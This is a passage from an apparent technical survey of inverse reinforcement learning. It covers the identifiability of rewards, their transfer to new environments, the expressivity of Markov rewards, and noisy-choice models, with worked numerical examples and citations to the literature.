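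*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same subspace for finite-horizon problems. It requires the potential to be zero after the last step, since a nonzero potential there would leave a reward term that depends on where the agent finishes.

### Whether the indicator reward explains anything

One objection to the indicator reward is that it merely restates the policy. The policy lists one action for each state, and the reward assigns a 1 to each listed action. We can write this reward down without knowing anything about the environment, even for a policy drawn at random. If this counts as an explanation, then we can explain any behavior by saying that the agent wanted to do it.

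How much the complaint matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that the preferences inferred by inverse reinforcement learning need to be the agent's real ones if the goal is to understand the agent, but not if the goal is to imitate it. For imitation in the same environment, the indicator reward works perfectly but is unnecessary, since one could copy the policy directly.

The best reply is that two rewards can have the same optimal policy in one environment and different optimal policies in another. Metelli and colleagues give this as a main reason to infer a reward, because a copied policy is tied to the environment it came from. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward transferable if its optimal policy under new transition laws matches that of the expert's true reward.

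For the two-state agent that always goes to state 1, the state reward $(1, 0)$ and the indicator reward both make the policy strictly optimal. Suppose we swap the effects of the actions in state 2, so that "switch" keeps the agent there and "stay" moves it to state 1. Under the state reward, the agent should now choose "stay" in state 2, but under the indicator reward it should keep choosing "switch" and remain there forever. The indicator reward makes the observed policy strictly optimal in every environment, so it predicts that the agent will never adapt to a change in its environment. This is a definite claim that the agent acts from habit, and seeing the agent choose "stay" after the swap would refute it, so the complaint is right only about the original environment.

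A change of environment can also make a trivial reward favour some policies over others. If the traveller's rewards stay as in the last column of the table, but the train from San Jose returns to San Francisco instead of going on to Berkeley, the traveller can collect 10 for each departure from San Francisco and avoid the charge of 9 for leaving Berkeley. Shuttling between San Francisco and San Jose is then worth about 52.6 from San Francisco, while staying in San Francisco is still worth only 10. The reward was trivial only under the old timetable because its entries depended on the old transition probabilities. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the shaping could be written as $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, which is trivial in every environment.

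Transfer is a way to test a reward after choosing it, but a reward that passes in the first environment may still be wrong in the second. Metelli and colleagues explain that we can infer from an observed action that the alternatives are no better, but not how much worse they are, and these unknown losses can matter in a new environment. To rule this out, they assume that every reward feasible in the first environment is also feasible for the policy the expert would follow in the second. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting.

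For an expert with one action per state, the assumption gives away the whole point of transfer. The indicator reward is feasible in the first environment, so it would have to be feasible in the second. But there it makes only the old policy optimal. The assumption can therefore hold only if the expert behaves identically in both environments, and in that case a copied policy would transfer just as well. To learn how an expert adapts, one needs either further assumptions about the reward or further observations, for instance of the same expert in other environments. (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose those environments.)

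### Choosing one reward from the set

Sometimes there is no further information and someone has to act anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner who knows the expert's policy in one environment and must act in another, possibly under a new cost limit. They sort the existing methods by how they treat the feasible set:

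- "Best-case" methods pick any feasible reward and hope that it is the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli find this overly optimistic, and the indicator reward shows how badly it can go.
- "Worst-case" methods pick the policy whose largest possible shortfall, over all feasible rewards within some bounds, is smallest. This can be too cautious and is hard to compute.
- "On-average" methods minimize the average shortfall, given some weighting of the rewards.

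Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average. A policy's shortfall is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. When we average over rewards, the best achievable return is the same number whatever policy we choose, and the policy's own return becomes its return under the average reward, because return is linear in the reward. So we can plan with the average reward, or centroid, instead of solving the new environment for every feasible reward. The paper derives closed-form expressions for the centroids and an algorithm that estimates them from recorded demonstrations.

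The average depends on the weights, and weights that look neutral may not be. A common choice treats all rewards with entries between $-1$ and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before anyone has observed anything. The two-state world illustrates it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the four entries of the reward drawn independently and uniformly from that range, the chance that each policy is optimal works out as follows:

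| Policy | Chance of being optimal |
|---|---|
| Always to 1 | 34% |
| Always to 2 | 34% |
| Always switch | 29% |
| Always stay | 3% |

"Always stay" does so poorly because it is optimal only when the rewards for staying in the two states are almost equal. Otherwise a patient agent would move to the better state. Lazzati and Metelli therefore propose weights that give equal probability to every policy an optimal expert could demonstrate. They take the centroid of the feasible rewards within a bounded region adjusted accordingly.

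Even if we treat policies equally, we still don't know how the expert would adapt. Suppose we bound the feasible set by letting each $V(s)$ range from $-10$ to 10 and each loss for an unplayed action from 0 to 1. The reward is linear in these numbers, so we can find the centroid by averaging them. The average value is 0 and the average loss is one half. The centroid therefore assigns 0 to the observed action and $-\tfrac12$ to every other, which is the indicator reward up to a constant and a change of scale. Widening the bounds on $V$ symmetrically would not change the centroid.

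With these bounds, a learner who plans with the centroid repeats the observed policy in any new environment. This is a reasonable default for a learner with no other information. When a new cost limit rules out the old policy, the learner sensibly departs from it as little as possible, with early departures counting more than late ones. But in the rewired two-state world, the learner keeps choosing "switch" in state 2. To justify doing anything else, it would need a reason to think that the expert cares about states rather than actions, and the observed policy alone can't provide one.

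## Different actions in the same state

Suppose the agent in the two-state world stays in state 1 on some visits and switches on others, either by alternating or by following a longer fixed pattern. The state alone no longer determines the action, so this behaviour isn't a policy in the sense used so far.

The reward and the next state still depend only on the current state and action. The best return available from state 1 is therefore a fixed number, whatever the agent did earlier, and an optimal agent must achieve it on every visit. If it does so by staying on one visit and by switching on another, the two actions are equally good:

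$$Q(1,\text{stay}) = Q(1,\text{switch}).$$

No reward can strictly rationalize this behaviour, because staying would have to be better than switching and also worse. A reward can rationalize it weakly, but only with a tie between the two actions. Whether such a reward can be non-trivial depends on the class of rewards. (Random errors by the agent, or mistakes in the record of its actions, would produce the same pattern. Later sections deal with both.)

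### How many ties leave only constants

With state rewards, a tie between actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ is one linear equation:

$$\sum_{s'} \bigl(P_a(s,s') - P_b(s,s')\bigr)V(s') = 0.$$

In the two-state world, this equation is $V(1) = V(2)$, so a single tie rules out all but constant rewards, whatever the agent does in state 2.

In larger worlds, a single tie usually still allows rewards that are not constant. Suppose the traveller sometimes stays in San Francisco and sometimes goes to San Jose, always stays in San Jose, and always leaves Berkeley for San Francisco. The tie gives $V(F) = V(J)$, and the other two choices only require these cities to be worth at least as much as Berkeley. A reward of 1 in San Francisco and San Jose and 0 in Berkeley explains the behaviour. If the traveller sometimes stays in Berkeley too, a second tie gives $V(B) = V(F)$, and only constant rewards explain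 the behaviour.

Every tie holds when all $n$ values are equal, so ties alone can force the values to be equal only if $n-1$ of the equations are linearly independent. A state in which the agent uses $m$ different actions contributes at most $m-1$ independent equations. Forcing equality in the 5-by-5 grid takes 24 independent equations, and each square contributes at most three, so the agent would have to vary its moves in at least eight squares. If it never used more than two moves in the same square, it would have to vary them in all 24 squares outside the goal.

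Inequalities can also make all the values equal even when the agent has never taken different actions in the same state, as they did for the traveller who always circled.

Some ties do not constrain the reward. If staying and waiting have the same effect, an agent that sometimes stays and sometimes waits adds only the equation $0 = 0$. Other sets of ties leave rewards that are trivial but not constant, such as those that differ only between odd and even cities on the four-city ring. In general, the ties leave only trivial rewards when they have the same rank as all the differences between actions together.

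Even a non-trivial reward is a fragile explanation if it depends on a tie. Any change, however small, to the reward for San Jose alone would make one of the traveller's two choices in San Francisco suboptimal. If we drew rewards at random from a continuous distribution, two actions with different effects would tie with probability zero.

### Penalizing what the agent never does

A policy that takes different actions in the same state is easier to explain when the reward can depend on the action. In the formula for all feasible action rewards, a second action in a state only requires that action's loss to be zero, which reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one.

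Suppose the two-state agent uses both actions in state 1 but always switches in state 2. A reward of $-1$ for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else explains this, because the agent always receives 0, the highest reward available. A non-trivial reward of this kind exists if the agent leaves at least one action unused in some state. The coin-tossing traveller takes every action in every state, so no such reward exists for it.

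This explanation accounts for why the agent never stays in state 2, but not for why it stays in state 1 on only some visits.

### Two states that look alike

An observer may also see an agent act differently in two separate states that look the same. For example, a robot might inspect two identical floors of a building. From the hall on each floor, it can enter either the red room or the blue room, and then it takes the lift to the other floor's hall. It always enters the red room on floor 1 and the blue room on floor 2.

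If each room has its own reward, the robot's two choices don't conflict. They only require the red room to be worth at least as much as the blue room on floor 1, and the blue room at least as much as the red room on floor 2. A reward of 1 for the two rooms the robot enters and 0 for the others makes its choices strictly optimal.

If the reward depends only on what a place looks like, the two red rooms share one reward and the two blue rooms share another. The choice on floor 1 then requires $r(\text{red}) \ge r(\text{blue})$ and the choice on floor 2 requires $r(\text{blue}) \ge r(\text{red})$, so the two rewards must be equal. Halls could still have a different reward from rooms, but such a reward function would be trivial, because the robot alternates between halls and rooms whatever it does.

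Suppose instead that both halls open onto the same red room and the same blue room. With state rewards, choosing red in hall 1 and blue in hall 2 means making opposite choices between the same two options, like the hikers' choices of hut. The two rooms must therefore tie, even if the halls look different and have different rewards. With action rewards, a tie follows only if the difference in reward between the red door and the blue door must be the same in both halls. Otherwise, a higher reward for the red door in hall 1 and for the blue door in hall 2 can explain both choices.

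Whether a reward should treat lookalike states the same is a judgement about the agent. One possible reason to do so is that the agent can't tell the floors apart, but a robot with that limitation and no memory of the last floor could not reliably choose red on one and blue on the other.

### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers ties from the perspective of a reward designer. The designer has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward under which exactly these policies are optimal, so that a learning agent will end up with one of them. The reward may depend on the current state and action but not on the history. The paper proves that no such reward exists for some sets of policies.

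The central example has two rooms and two actions, $a$ and $b$, both of which move the agent to the other room. Alice accepts "$a$ in room 1, $b$ in room 2" and "$b$ in room 1, $a$ in room 2", but not the same action in both rooms. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the rewards for the two actions in room 1, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ those in room 2. Starting from room 1, the policy "$a$ then $b$" has the value

$$V_{ab} = \frac{x_a + \gamma y_b}{1 - \gamma^2},$$

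and the other three policies have values of the same form. Each reward appears once on each side of the equation

$$V_{ab} + V_{ba} = V_{aa} + V_{bb}.$$

Suppose "$a$ then $b$" and "$b$ then $a$" both earn the highest possible value $M$. Then "$a$ then $a$" and "$b$ then $b$" together earn $2M$. Neither can earn more than $M$, so each earns exactly $M$, and all four policies are optimal.

The paper also considers a more lenient standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. No reward meets this standard either, because the equation gives the two pairs of policies the same total value, so both policies in one pair cannot be worth more than both in the other. The lenient standard helps with other sets. If only "$b$ then $b$" is unacceptable, a reward of 1 for $a$ in either room meets the standard. With $\gamma = 0.9$,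 the three acceptable policies are worth 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one is worth 0.

For the stricter standard, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a complete answer. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some action reward exactly when one can list the permitted actions in each state, and the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists. To obtain such a set, pay 0 for permitted actions and $-1$ for all others. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so the best actions in each state form the lists. (This requires optimality in every state. An agent judged only by its return from the starting state loses nothing by choosing badly in a state it never reaches.)

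This makes it easy to count the sets that a reward can express. With two states and two actions, each state has three possible lists, so a reward can express 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of policies. With four states and three actions, it can express $7^4 = 2{,}401$ sets out of about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets for each setting, in worlds of about this size, and tested whether a reward could express them. In nearly every setting, a reward could not express some of the sets, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed in more states.

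Another of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always left, always up, always right and always down. If all four are optimal, every move is optimal in every square, so wandering in no fixed direction is optimal too. A blog post by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, uses a robot that should go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both directions are optimal, shuttling between two neighbouring squares is also optimal, because the right move depends on which way the robot was already going.

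A simple test covers all these cases, including under the lenient standard. Abel, Dabney and colleagues observe in their appendix that any acceptable policy must be reachable from any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the acceptable set. If an acceptable policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it, and the improved policy must also be acceptable because it is at least as good as the original. Repeating this leads to an optimal policy, and swapping tied actions one state at a time leads from one optimal policy to another. The four one-direction policies fail this test because they differ from each other in every square, so the first change leaves the set.

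*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of policies, while the original claims only that some do. The stronger version fails in a world with a single state, where Alice can reward exactly the actions she accepts. The same test shows that it is true whenever at least two states offer a choice. If the actions everywhere else are fixed and Alice accepts only "$a$ then $b$" and "$b$ then $a$" in those two states, no single change leads from one policy to the other within the set, so the set is inexpressible.

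### What a failed linear program shows

Abel and colleagues turn Alice's problem into a linear program. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same value, and it requires every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state to be worth at least $\varepsilon$ less. The program then makes $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the result is positive, the program has found a suitable reward. If not, the algorithm reports that none exists. The margin $\varepsilon$ is there because the zero reward would satisfy the weak inequalities. (The published pseudocode lists no bound on the rewards, but it needs one, since doubling a successful reward also doubles $\varepsilon$.)

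In the example with two rooms, leave out the common factor $1/(1-\gamma^2)$. The equality is $x_a - x_b = \gamma(y_a - y_b)$. Comparing "$a$ then $b$" with the two unacceptable policies gives

$$\gamma(y_b - y_a) \ge \varepsilon, \qquad x_a - x_b \ge \varepsilon.$$

Because of the equality, the two left-hand sides add up to zero. So $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, and no positive margin is possible.

This failure means that no action reward makes these policies, and no others, optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning can still have a solution for an agent that follows "$a$ then $b$" one day and "$b$ then $a$" the next, because an observer doesn't require the other policies to be worse. For example, if the rooms also had a third action that the agent never took, a penalty on that action would be a non-trivial explanation, although Alice's program would still fail.

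Alice can get what she wants if she uses more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several rewards and calls a policy acceptable if its return under each one reaches a minimum. In the example, the first reward is 1 for each use of $b$ and the second is $-1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four deterministic policies have discounted totals of $b$'s of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10. Minimum returns of 2 and $-8$ require a total between 2 and 8, which selects the two policies Alice wants. But a policy that chooses $b$ with probability 1/2 in each room has a total of 5, so it also passes.

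### Whether the same state ever comes back

All these results assume that an agent can return to an earlier state. Richard Ngo disputes this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, the blog post with the traveller who circles through three cities. When the traveller returns to San Francisco, he is slightly older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. Strictly speaking, he is in a new state, so making a different choice there doesn't contradict his earlier one.

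Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts one a second later. Decision theory allows this, though we would normally call it inconsistent. The person ends up with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one, whereas accepting the first offer would have left them without that memory, and they may care about the difference.

The mathematics supports him, because if the state records the agent's whole history, a state reward can make any deterministic behaviour strictly optimal. The reward is 1 for every history whose latest action was the one the agent was observed to take, and 0 otherwise, which is the indicator reward expressed as a state reward. Adding only a clock to the state removes the conflict between an action at noon and a different one at one o'clock, but choices made in different states at the same time can still conflict.

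Usually a little memory is enough. Suppose the two-state agent spends two steps in state 1, goes to state 2 for one step, comes back, and repeats this forever. In state 1 it first stays and then switches, so with the original two states only constant rewards explain it. Now let the state also record how many steps in a row the agent has spent in state 1. Pay 1 for the first step there, 1 for the second, and nothing for later steps or for state 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are:

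| State | Value |
|---|---|
| State 1, first step | 7.01 |
| State 1, second step | 6.68 |
| State 1, third step or later | 5.68 |
| State 2 | 6.31 |

After one step in state 1, staying leads to 6.68 and switching to 6.31. After two steps, staying leads to 5.68 and switching still leads to 6.31. The agent's behaviour is now strictly optimal and has an ordinary explanation, which is that state 1 is rewarding at first but becomes less so as the agent stays there.

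Some goals require such memory. Ngo mentions an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single year is enough to tell whether she has succeeded. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that dislikes risk. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the two random amounts are equally likely and the agent values its total by the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. The second plan is better when $\lambda$ is above 2, so the agent makes different choices in what looks like the same situation. Recording the first amount in the state removes the conflict.

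According to Bowling and colleagues, ordinary rewards require that adding the same first step to two possible futures never reverses the agent's preference between them. Alice violates this assumption because she prefers $b$ in room 2 after $a$ in room 1, but prefers $a$ in room 2 after $b$ in room 1. They report that suitably enlarging the state resolves this case too. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on rewards that depend on the past, shows how to generate the enlarged states automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a more recent tool, the reward machine, which keeps just enough memory for the reward to depend only on the current state again.

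Ngo concludes from his objection that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and that a looser, openly subjective idea of "goal-directedness" should replace it. His post considers two definitions of coherence, one based on momentary states of the world and one on whole histories. In a later note, he writes that he is no longer confident these definitions are useful, but he still stands by the argument overall.

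Any behaviour can be explained by a reward under some description of the states, so a claim that no reward explains a behaviour is incomplete until it names the states. Once the observer has fixed them, the claim is true or false and can be tested. The hypothesis that the agent cares only about which of the two states it is in fails if the agent both stays and switches in state 1, unless it is indifferent. The hypothesis that the agent gets bored after two steps fits this behaviour, but a third step in a row in state 1 would refute it. If the state records everything, no future action could count against the hypothesis that some reward explains the behaviour, so that hypothesis predicts nothing.

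The observer can also use a failure to decide where to look next. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* recommends its algorithms as a way to find out when a description of the state is too poor for the task. A sensible place to start is the simplest description that is rich enough to predict the next state. If an agent acts differently in two situations that this description treats as the same, the cause must be something that doesn't affect what can happen next. Starting there keeps the observer from inventing a new state each time the agent does something surprising, though it doesn't settle every dispute, because a person's memories do affect what happens next.

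### With a deadline

If the agent has a deadline, the number of steps left affects what it can still achieve, so the best action in a state can change even though the reward doesn't. Adding the number of steps left to the state accounts for this without guessing what the agent remembers. Ngo's post assumes an infinite horizon, which excludes this case.

Suppose an agent at home can stay, for a reward of 1, or go out, for a reward of 0. Coming back on the next step gives a reward of 3. The agent has three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its best plan is to go out, come back and then stay, for a total of $0 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 3.51$. Staying first, then going out and coming back, gives 3.43. On the last step the agent should stay at home, because it has no time left to come back and receive the reward of 3.

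When the agent is at home, it therefore goes out at some times and stays at others, and each action is strictly better when the agent takes it. Without a deadline, the same reward would make it go out every time. An observer who mistakenly assumed an infinite horizon would conclude that going out and staying were equally good. An observer who knows the deadline can conclude that two actions are equally good only if the agent takes both in the same state with the same number of steps left.

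### Agents that prefer variety

Under an ordinary reward, the return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so an agent may be indifferent between two courses of action, but mixing them never does better than the better of the two. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* studies agents that instead maximize a concave function of the occupancy measure, and these agents can strictly prefer a mixture.

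Let $d(1)$ and $d(2)$ be the discounted shares of time that the two-state agent spends in each state, and suppose it maximizes

$$F(d) = -\tfrac12\bigl(d(1)^2 + d(2)^2\bigr).$$

The agent does best by dividing its time equally between the two states, which gives $F = -0.25$. If it starts in state 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, it can't achieve this by taking one fixed action in each state. Of those policies, always switching comes closest, with shares of 0.526 for state 1 and 0.474 for state 2. The agent can achieve an equal split by going to state 2 with probability 5/9 at every step, or by following a suitable fixed schedule, with no randomness, in which it sometimes stays in state 1 and sometimes switches.

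The paper shows that the usual feasible reward set can leave out such an agent's true reward. In its example, a captain prefers port A to port B, but he knows he makes mistakes, and a mistake on the way to A could take him into dangerous water. He heads for B because that route leaves more room for error. A captain with the same reward who never erred would sail to A, so the true reward is not in the feasible set for the observed route.

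The proposed replacement lets the reward for a state and action also depend on the occupancy measure. Such a reward is feasible if no other policy gets more reward than the observed one when the rewards are fixed at their values for the observed occupancy measure. This is the condition for an equilibrium in a game among many identical agents, which explains the paper's title. For the function $F$ above, the reward for being in state $s$ is the derivative of $F$, $-d(s)$, so it falls as the agent spends more time there.

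When the agent divides its time equally, both states give a reward of $-0.5$. The ordinary analysis, which finds only constant rewards for this agent, is therefore correct about the rewards at that point. It doesn't describe how they would change if the agent spent more time in one state than in the other, and this change keeps the agent moving between them. The observer can't infer the change from the observed behaviour alone, because a reward that is constant for every occupancy measure is also feasible. The wider class of rewards, which can depend on the occupancy measure, is also much harder to search. There are infinitely many occupancy measures, so the observer has to decide in advance what form the dependence may take.

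## Noisy choices, and what a second environment adds

When an optimal agent mixes two actions in one state, their frequencies carry no information about its reward. The frequencies do carry information in some models from machine learning and economics, where the agent takes better actions more often and the gap in value determines how much more often.

### Two reasons to choose at random

The machine learning version changes what the agent wants. It maximizes its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, where $\lambda$ is a positive number (unrelated to the penalty in the first linear programs). Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the best policy for such an agent as

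$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}},$$

where the values $Q$ and $V$ now include the entropy bonuses still to come. If one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, we get back the optimal agent of the earlier sections.

Economists keep the agent's objective unchanged and limit what the observer can see. Their standard example is John Rust's 1987 model of Harold Zurcher, who looked after a fleet of buses in Wisconsin. In the model, Zurcher decides each period whether to replace a bus's engine, and the observer knows only the mileage since the last replacement. Zurcher also knows other things about the bus, which add a random amount, called a shock, to the reward for each action. He always takes the better action, but the observer sees him keep one engine and replace another at the same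 mileage. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model.

The two models lead to the same formula if the shocks are independent and follow the type-1 extreme value distribution. The choice probabilities then have the form above with $\lambda = 1$, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015) note in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In Zurcher's case, though, two different actions at the same mileage are not evidence of a tie, because each action was strictly better when he took it.

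### From inequalities to equations

The denominator in the formula for $\pi$ equals $e^{V(s)/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms therefore gives $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Now write $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,V(s').$$

This is the earlier formula for feasible action rewards, except that the loss from every action is now $-\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$, which the observer can compute from the action frequencies. In the earlier formula, the loss from an action the agent never took could be any non-negative number. The inequalities have therefore become equations, and only $V$ remains free.

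Cao and colleagues prove that any function $V$ can be the value function for some reward that makes $\pi$ optimal. If $r$ is defined by the formula, then $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of the next state is $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$. Dividing this by $\lambda$, exponentiating and summing over the actions gives $e^{V(s)/\lambda}$, because the probabilities sum to 1. This means $V$ satisfies the equation that defines the entropy-seeking agent's value function. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the value function and $\pi$ is the optimal policy.

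The feasible set is therefore never empty when all the probabilities are positive. If an action has probability zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity and no finite reward fits. This rules out policies that always take the same action in the same state, which were the easiest to explain with an indicator reward.

Suppose the two-state agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and switches in state 2 with probability 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, two of its feasible rewards are:

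| State and action | Probability | Reward for V = (0, 0) | Reward for V = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1, switch | 0.1 | −2.30 | 7.70 |
| 2, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 2, switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |

Under the reward in the last column, the agent gets far more for leaving state 1 than for staying, but it still stays nine times out of ten because returning carries a penalty of 9.22. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which changes neither the noisy policy nor the optimal ones.

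With noisy choices, an agent with a constant reward, or any other trivial reward, takes all actions equally often. If one action is more frequent than another in some state, no trivial reward is feasible, so no extra condition is needed to exclude them. The coin-tossing traveller still has only trivial explanations. For a traveller who moves on 90% of the time, a reward that is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher for going than for staying in every city is feasible when $\lambda = 1$.

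When choices are noisy, the scale of the reward also affects behaviour. Doubling the reward makes a noisy agent's choices more consistent, though it wouldn't change an optimal agent's behaviour. An observer can infer the scale only if they know $\lambda$, because doubling both the reward and $\lambda$ leaves the behaviour unchanged.

### Why one environment cannot refute the model

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The observed probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ entries remain free. Having more unknowns than equations does not by itself guarantee a solution, because the equations might contradict each other. Tang (2009), in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes*, proves for two actions that they never do. If the payoffs are unrestricted, every pattern of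 choice probabilities is consistent with the model, even when the observer knows the exact distribution of the shocks. (Tang's statement includes probabilities of 0 and 1. These need shocks of limited size, since otherwise only an infinite payoff could produce them.)

The proof is short. For each action $a$, write $r_a$ and $\log \pi_a$ for the columns of its rewards and log probabilities. Multiply the reward formula by $(I - \gamma P_a)^{-1}$, and it becomes

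$$(I - \gamma P_a)^{-1} r_a = (I - \gamma P_a)^{-1} \lambda \log \pi_a + V.$$

The left-hand side is the total reward for taking action $a$ forever. Subtracting the same equation for action $b$ eliminates $V$, so the behaviour determines only how much better it would be in each state to take $a$ forever than $b$ forever. In the example above, staying forever from state 1 earns 12.1 more than switching forever under both rewards in the table. We can choose the rewards for $b$ freely and then solve for the rewards for $a$, because the matrix is invertible.

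The result already follows from Magnac and Thesmar (2002), *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, although Tang presents it as new. They showed, in a model with two periods, that exactly one set of payoffs fits any data once the observer has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoffs of one reference action. Their result also means that nobody can infer the discount factor from choices alone. Under the first reward in the table, for example, $V$ is constant, so the agent behaves just as it would if it had no interest in the future.

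Economists often resolve this ambiguity by setting the reference action's payoff to zero in every state, which selects one $V$ and therefore one reward. This choice doesn't affect predictions when the transitions stay the same and an intervention adds a fixed amount to some payoff, but it can make predictions about a changed environment wrong. In a three-state example of Tang's, setting the payoffs to zero gives predicted probabilities of 0.586, 0.357 and 0.808 for one of the actions after the transitions change. Setting them to half their true values gives 0.555, 0.364 and 0.830. Both predictions are wrong.

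The errors can be larger than that. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a model of American farmland twice, once setting some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero and once using land prices to help determine those costs. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but they predicted responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which works like a fertilizer tax.

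### Rewards that depend only on the state

The freedom disappears when the reward may depend only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same for all actions, so comparing two of them gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl(P_a(s,s') - P_b(s,s')\bigr)V(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a state reward explains the behaviour exactly when some $V$ solves all these equations. There are $n(k-1)$ equations in $n$ unknowns, but adding a constant to $V$ has no effect, so at most $n-1$ unknowns matter. The equations therefore always place at least one restriction on the behaviour.

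The two-state agent from the table fails the test. In both states, the equation sets the logarithm of the odds of going to state 1 equal to $\gamma(V(1) - V(2))/\lambda$, so the odds would have to be the same in both states. They are 9 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. No state reward explains this agent, although the reward $(1, 0)$ explained the noise-free agent that always goes to state 1.

For the traveller among three cities, who can move on or stay, the logarithms of the odds of moving on are proportional to $V(J) - V(F)$, $V(B) - V(J)$ and $V(F) - V(B)$. These differences add up to zero, so the three odds must multiply to 1. A traveller who moves on 90% of the time in every city has odds of 9 in each, and their product is 729. The feasible set is therefore empty for every value of $\lambda$, and even the constant rewards that explained the noise-free circle are excluded.

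A traveller who leaves San Francisco 80% of the time and each of the other two cities a third of the time has odds of leaving of 4, 1/2 and 1/2, and passes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the reward that explains this behaviour is about 1.3 lower in San Francisco than in the other two cities.

With noisy choices, every set of weights $p$ with $pA = 0$ gives an equation that the log odds must satisfy. This is stronger than the noise-free case, where such weights were a certificate only if none was negative. For the two-state agent, the weights are $(1, -1)$, which could not have been a certificate in the noise-free case.

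Frequencies estimated from finite data will almost never satisfy an equation exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $V$ that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible by one measure.

### The same agent in several environments

Observing the same agent in another environment restores some restrictions even when rewards depend on actions. In a noise-free example, an agent in one state chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which lead to $x$ or $y$. The agent never returns to the first state, and what happens after $x$ and $y$ is the same in every environment, so $V(x)$ and $V(y)$ do not change.

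| Environment | a leads to | b leads to | Observed choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | a | r(a) + γV(x) ≥ r(b) + γV(y) |
| 2 | y | x | a | r(a) + γV(y) ≥ r(b) + γV(x) |
| 3 | x | x | b | r(b) ≥ r(a) |

Adding the conditions for environments 1 and 2 gives $r(a) \ge r(b)$. Combined with the condition for environment 3, this forces $r(a) = r(b)$. The conditions for environments 1 and 2 then reduce to $V(x) \ge V(y)$ and $V(y) \ge V(x)$, so $V(x) = V(y)$. The agent is therefore indifferent in all three environments, and no strict solution exists.

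Any two of the three environments still allow a strict solution. In environments 1 and 2, the agent may like $a$. In environments 1 and 3, it may slightly prefer $b$ but care much more about reaching $x$. The same explanation works for environments 2 and 3, with $y$ in place of $x$. The indicator reward fails in environment 3 because it predicts that the agent repeats $a$ regardless of what the actions do.

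With noisy choices, let $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ be the odds of $a$ over $b$ in the three environments. The difference in reward contributes equally to all three log odds, while the difference between $x$ and $y$ adds to the first, reduces the second by the same amount and does not affect the third. Hence

$$o_1 \times o_2 = o_3^2.$$

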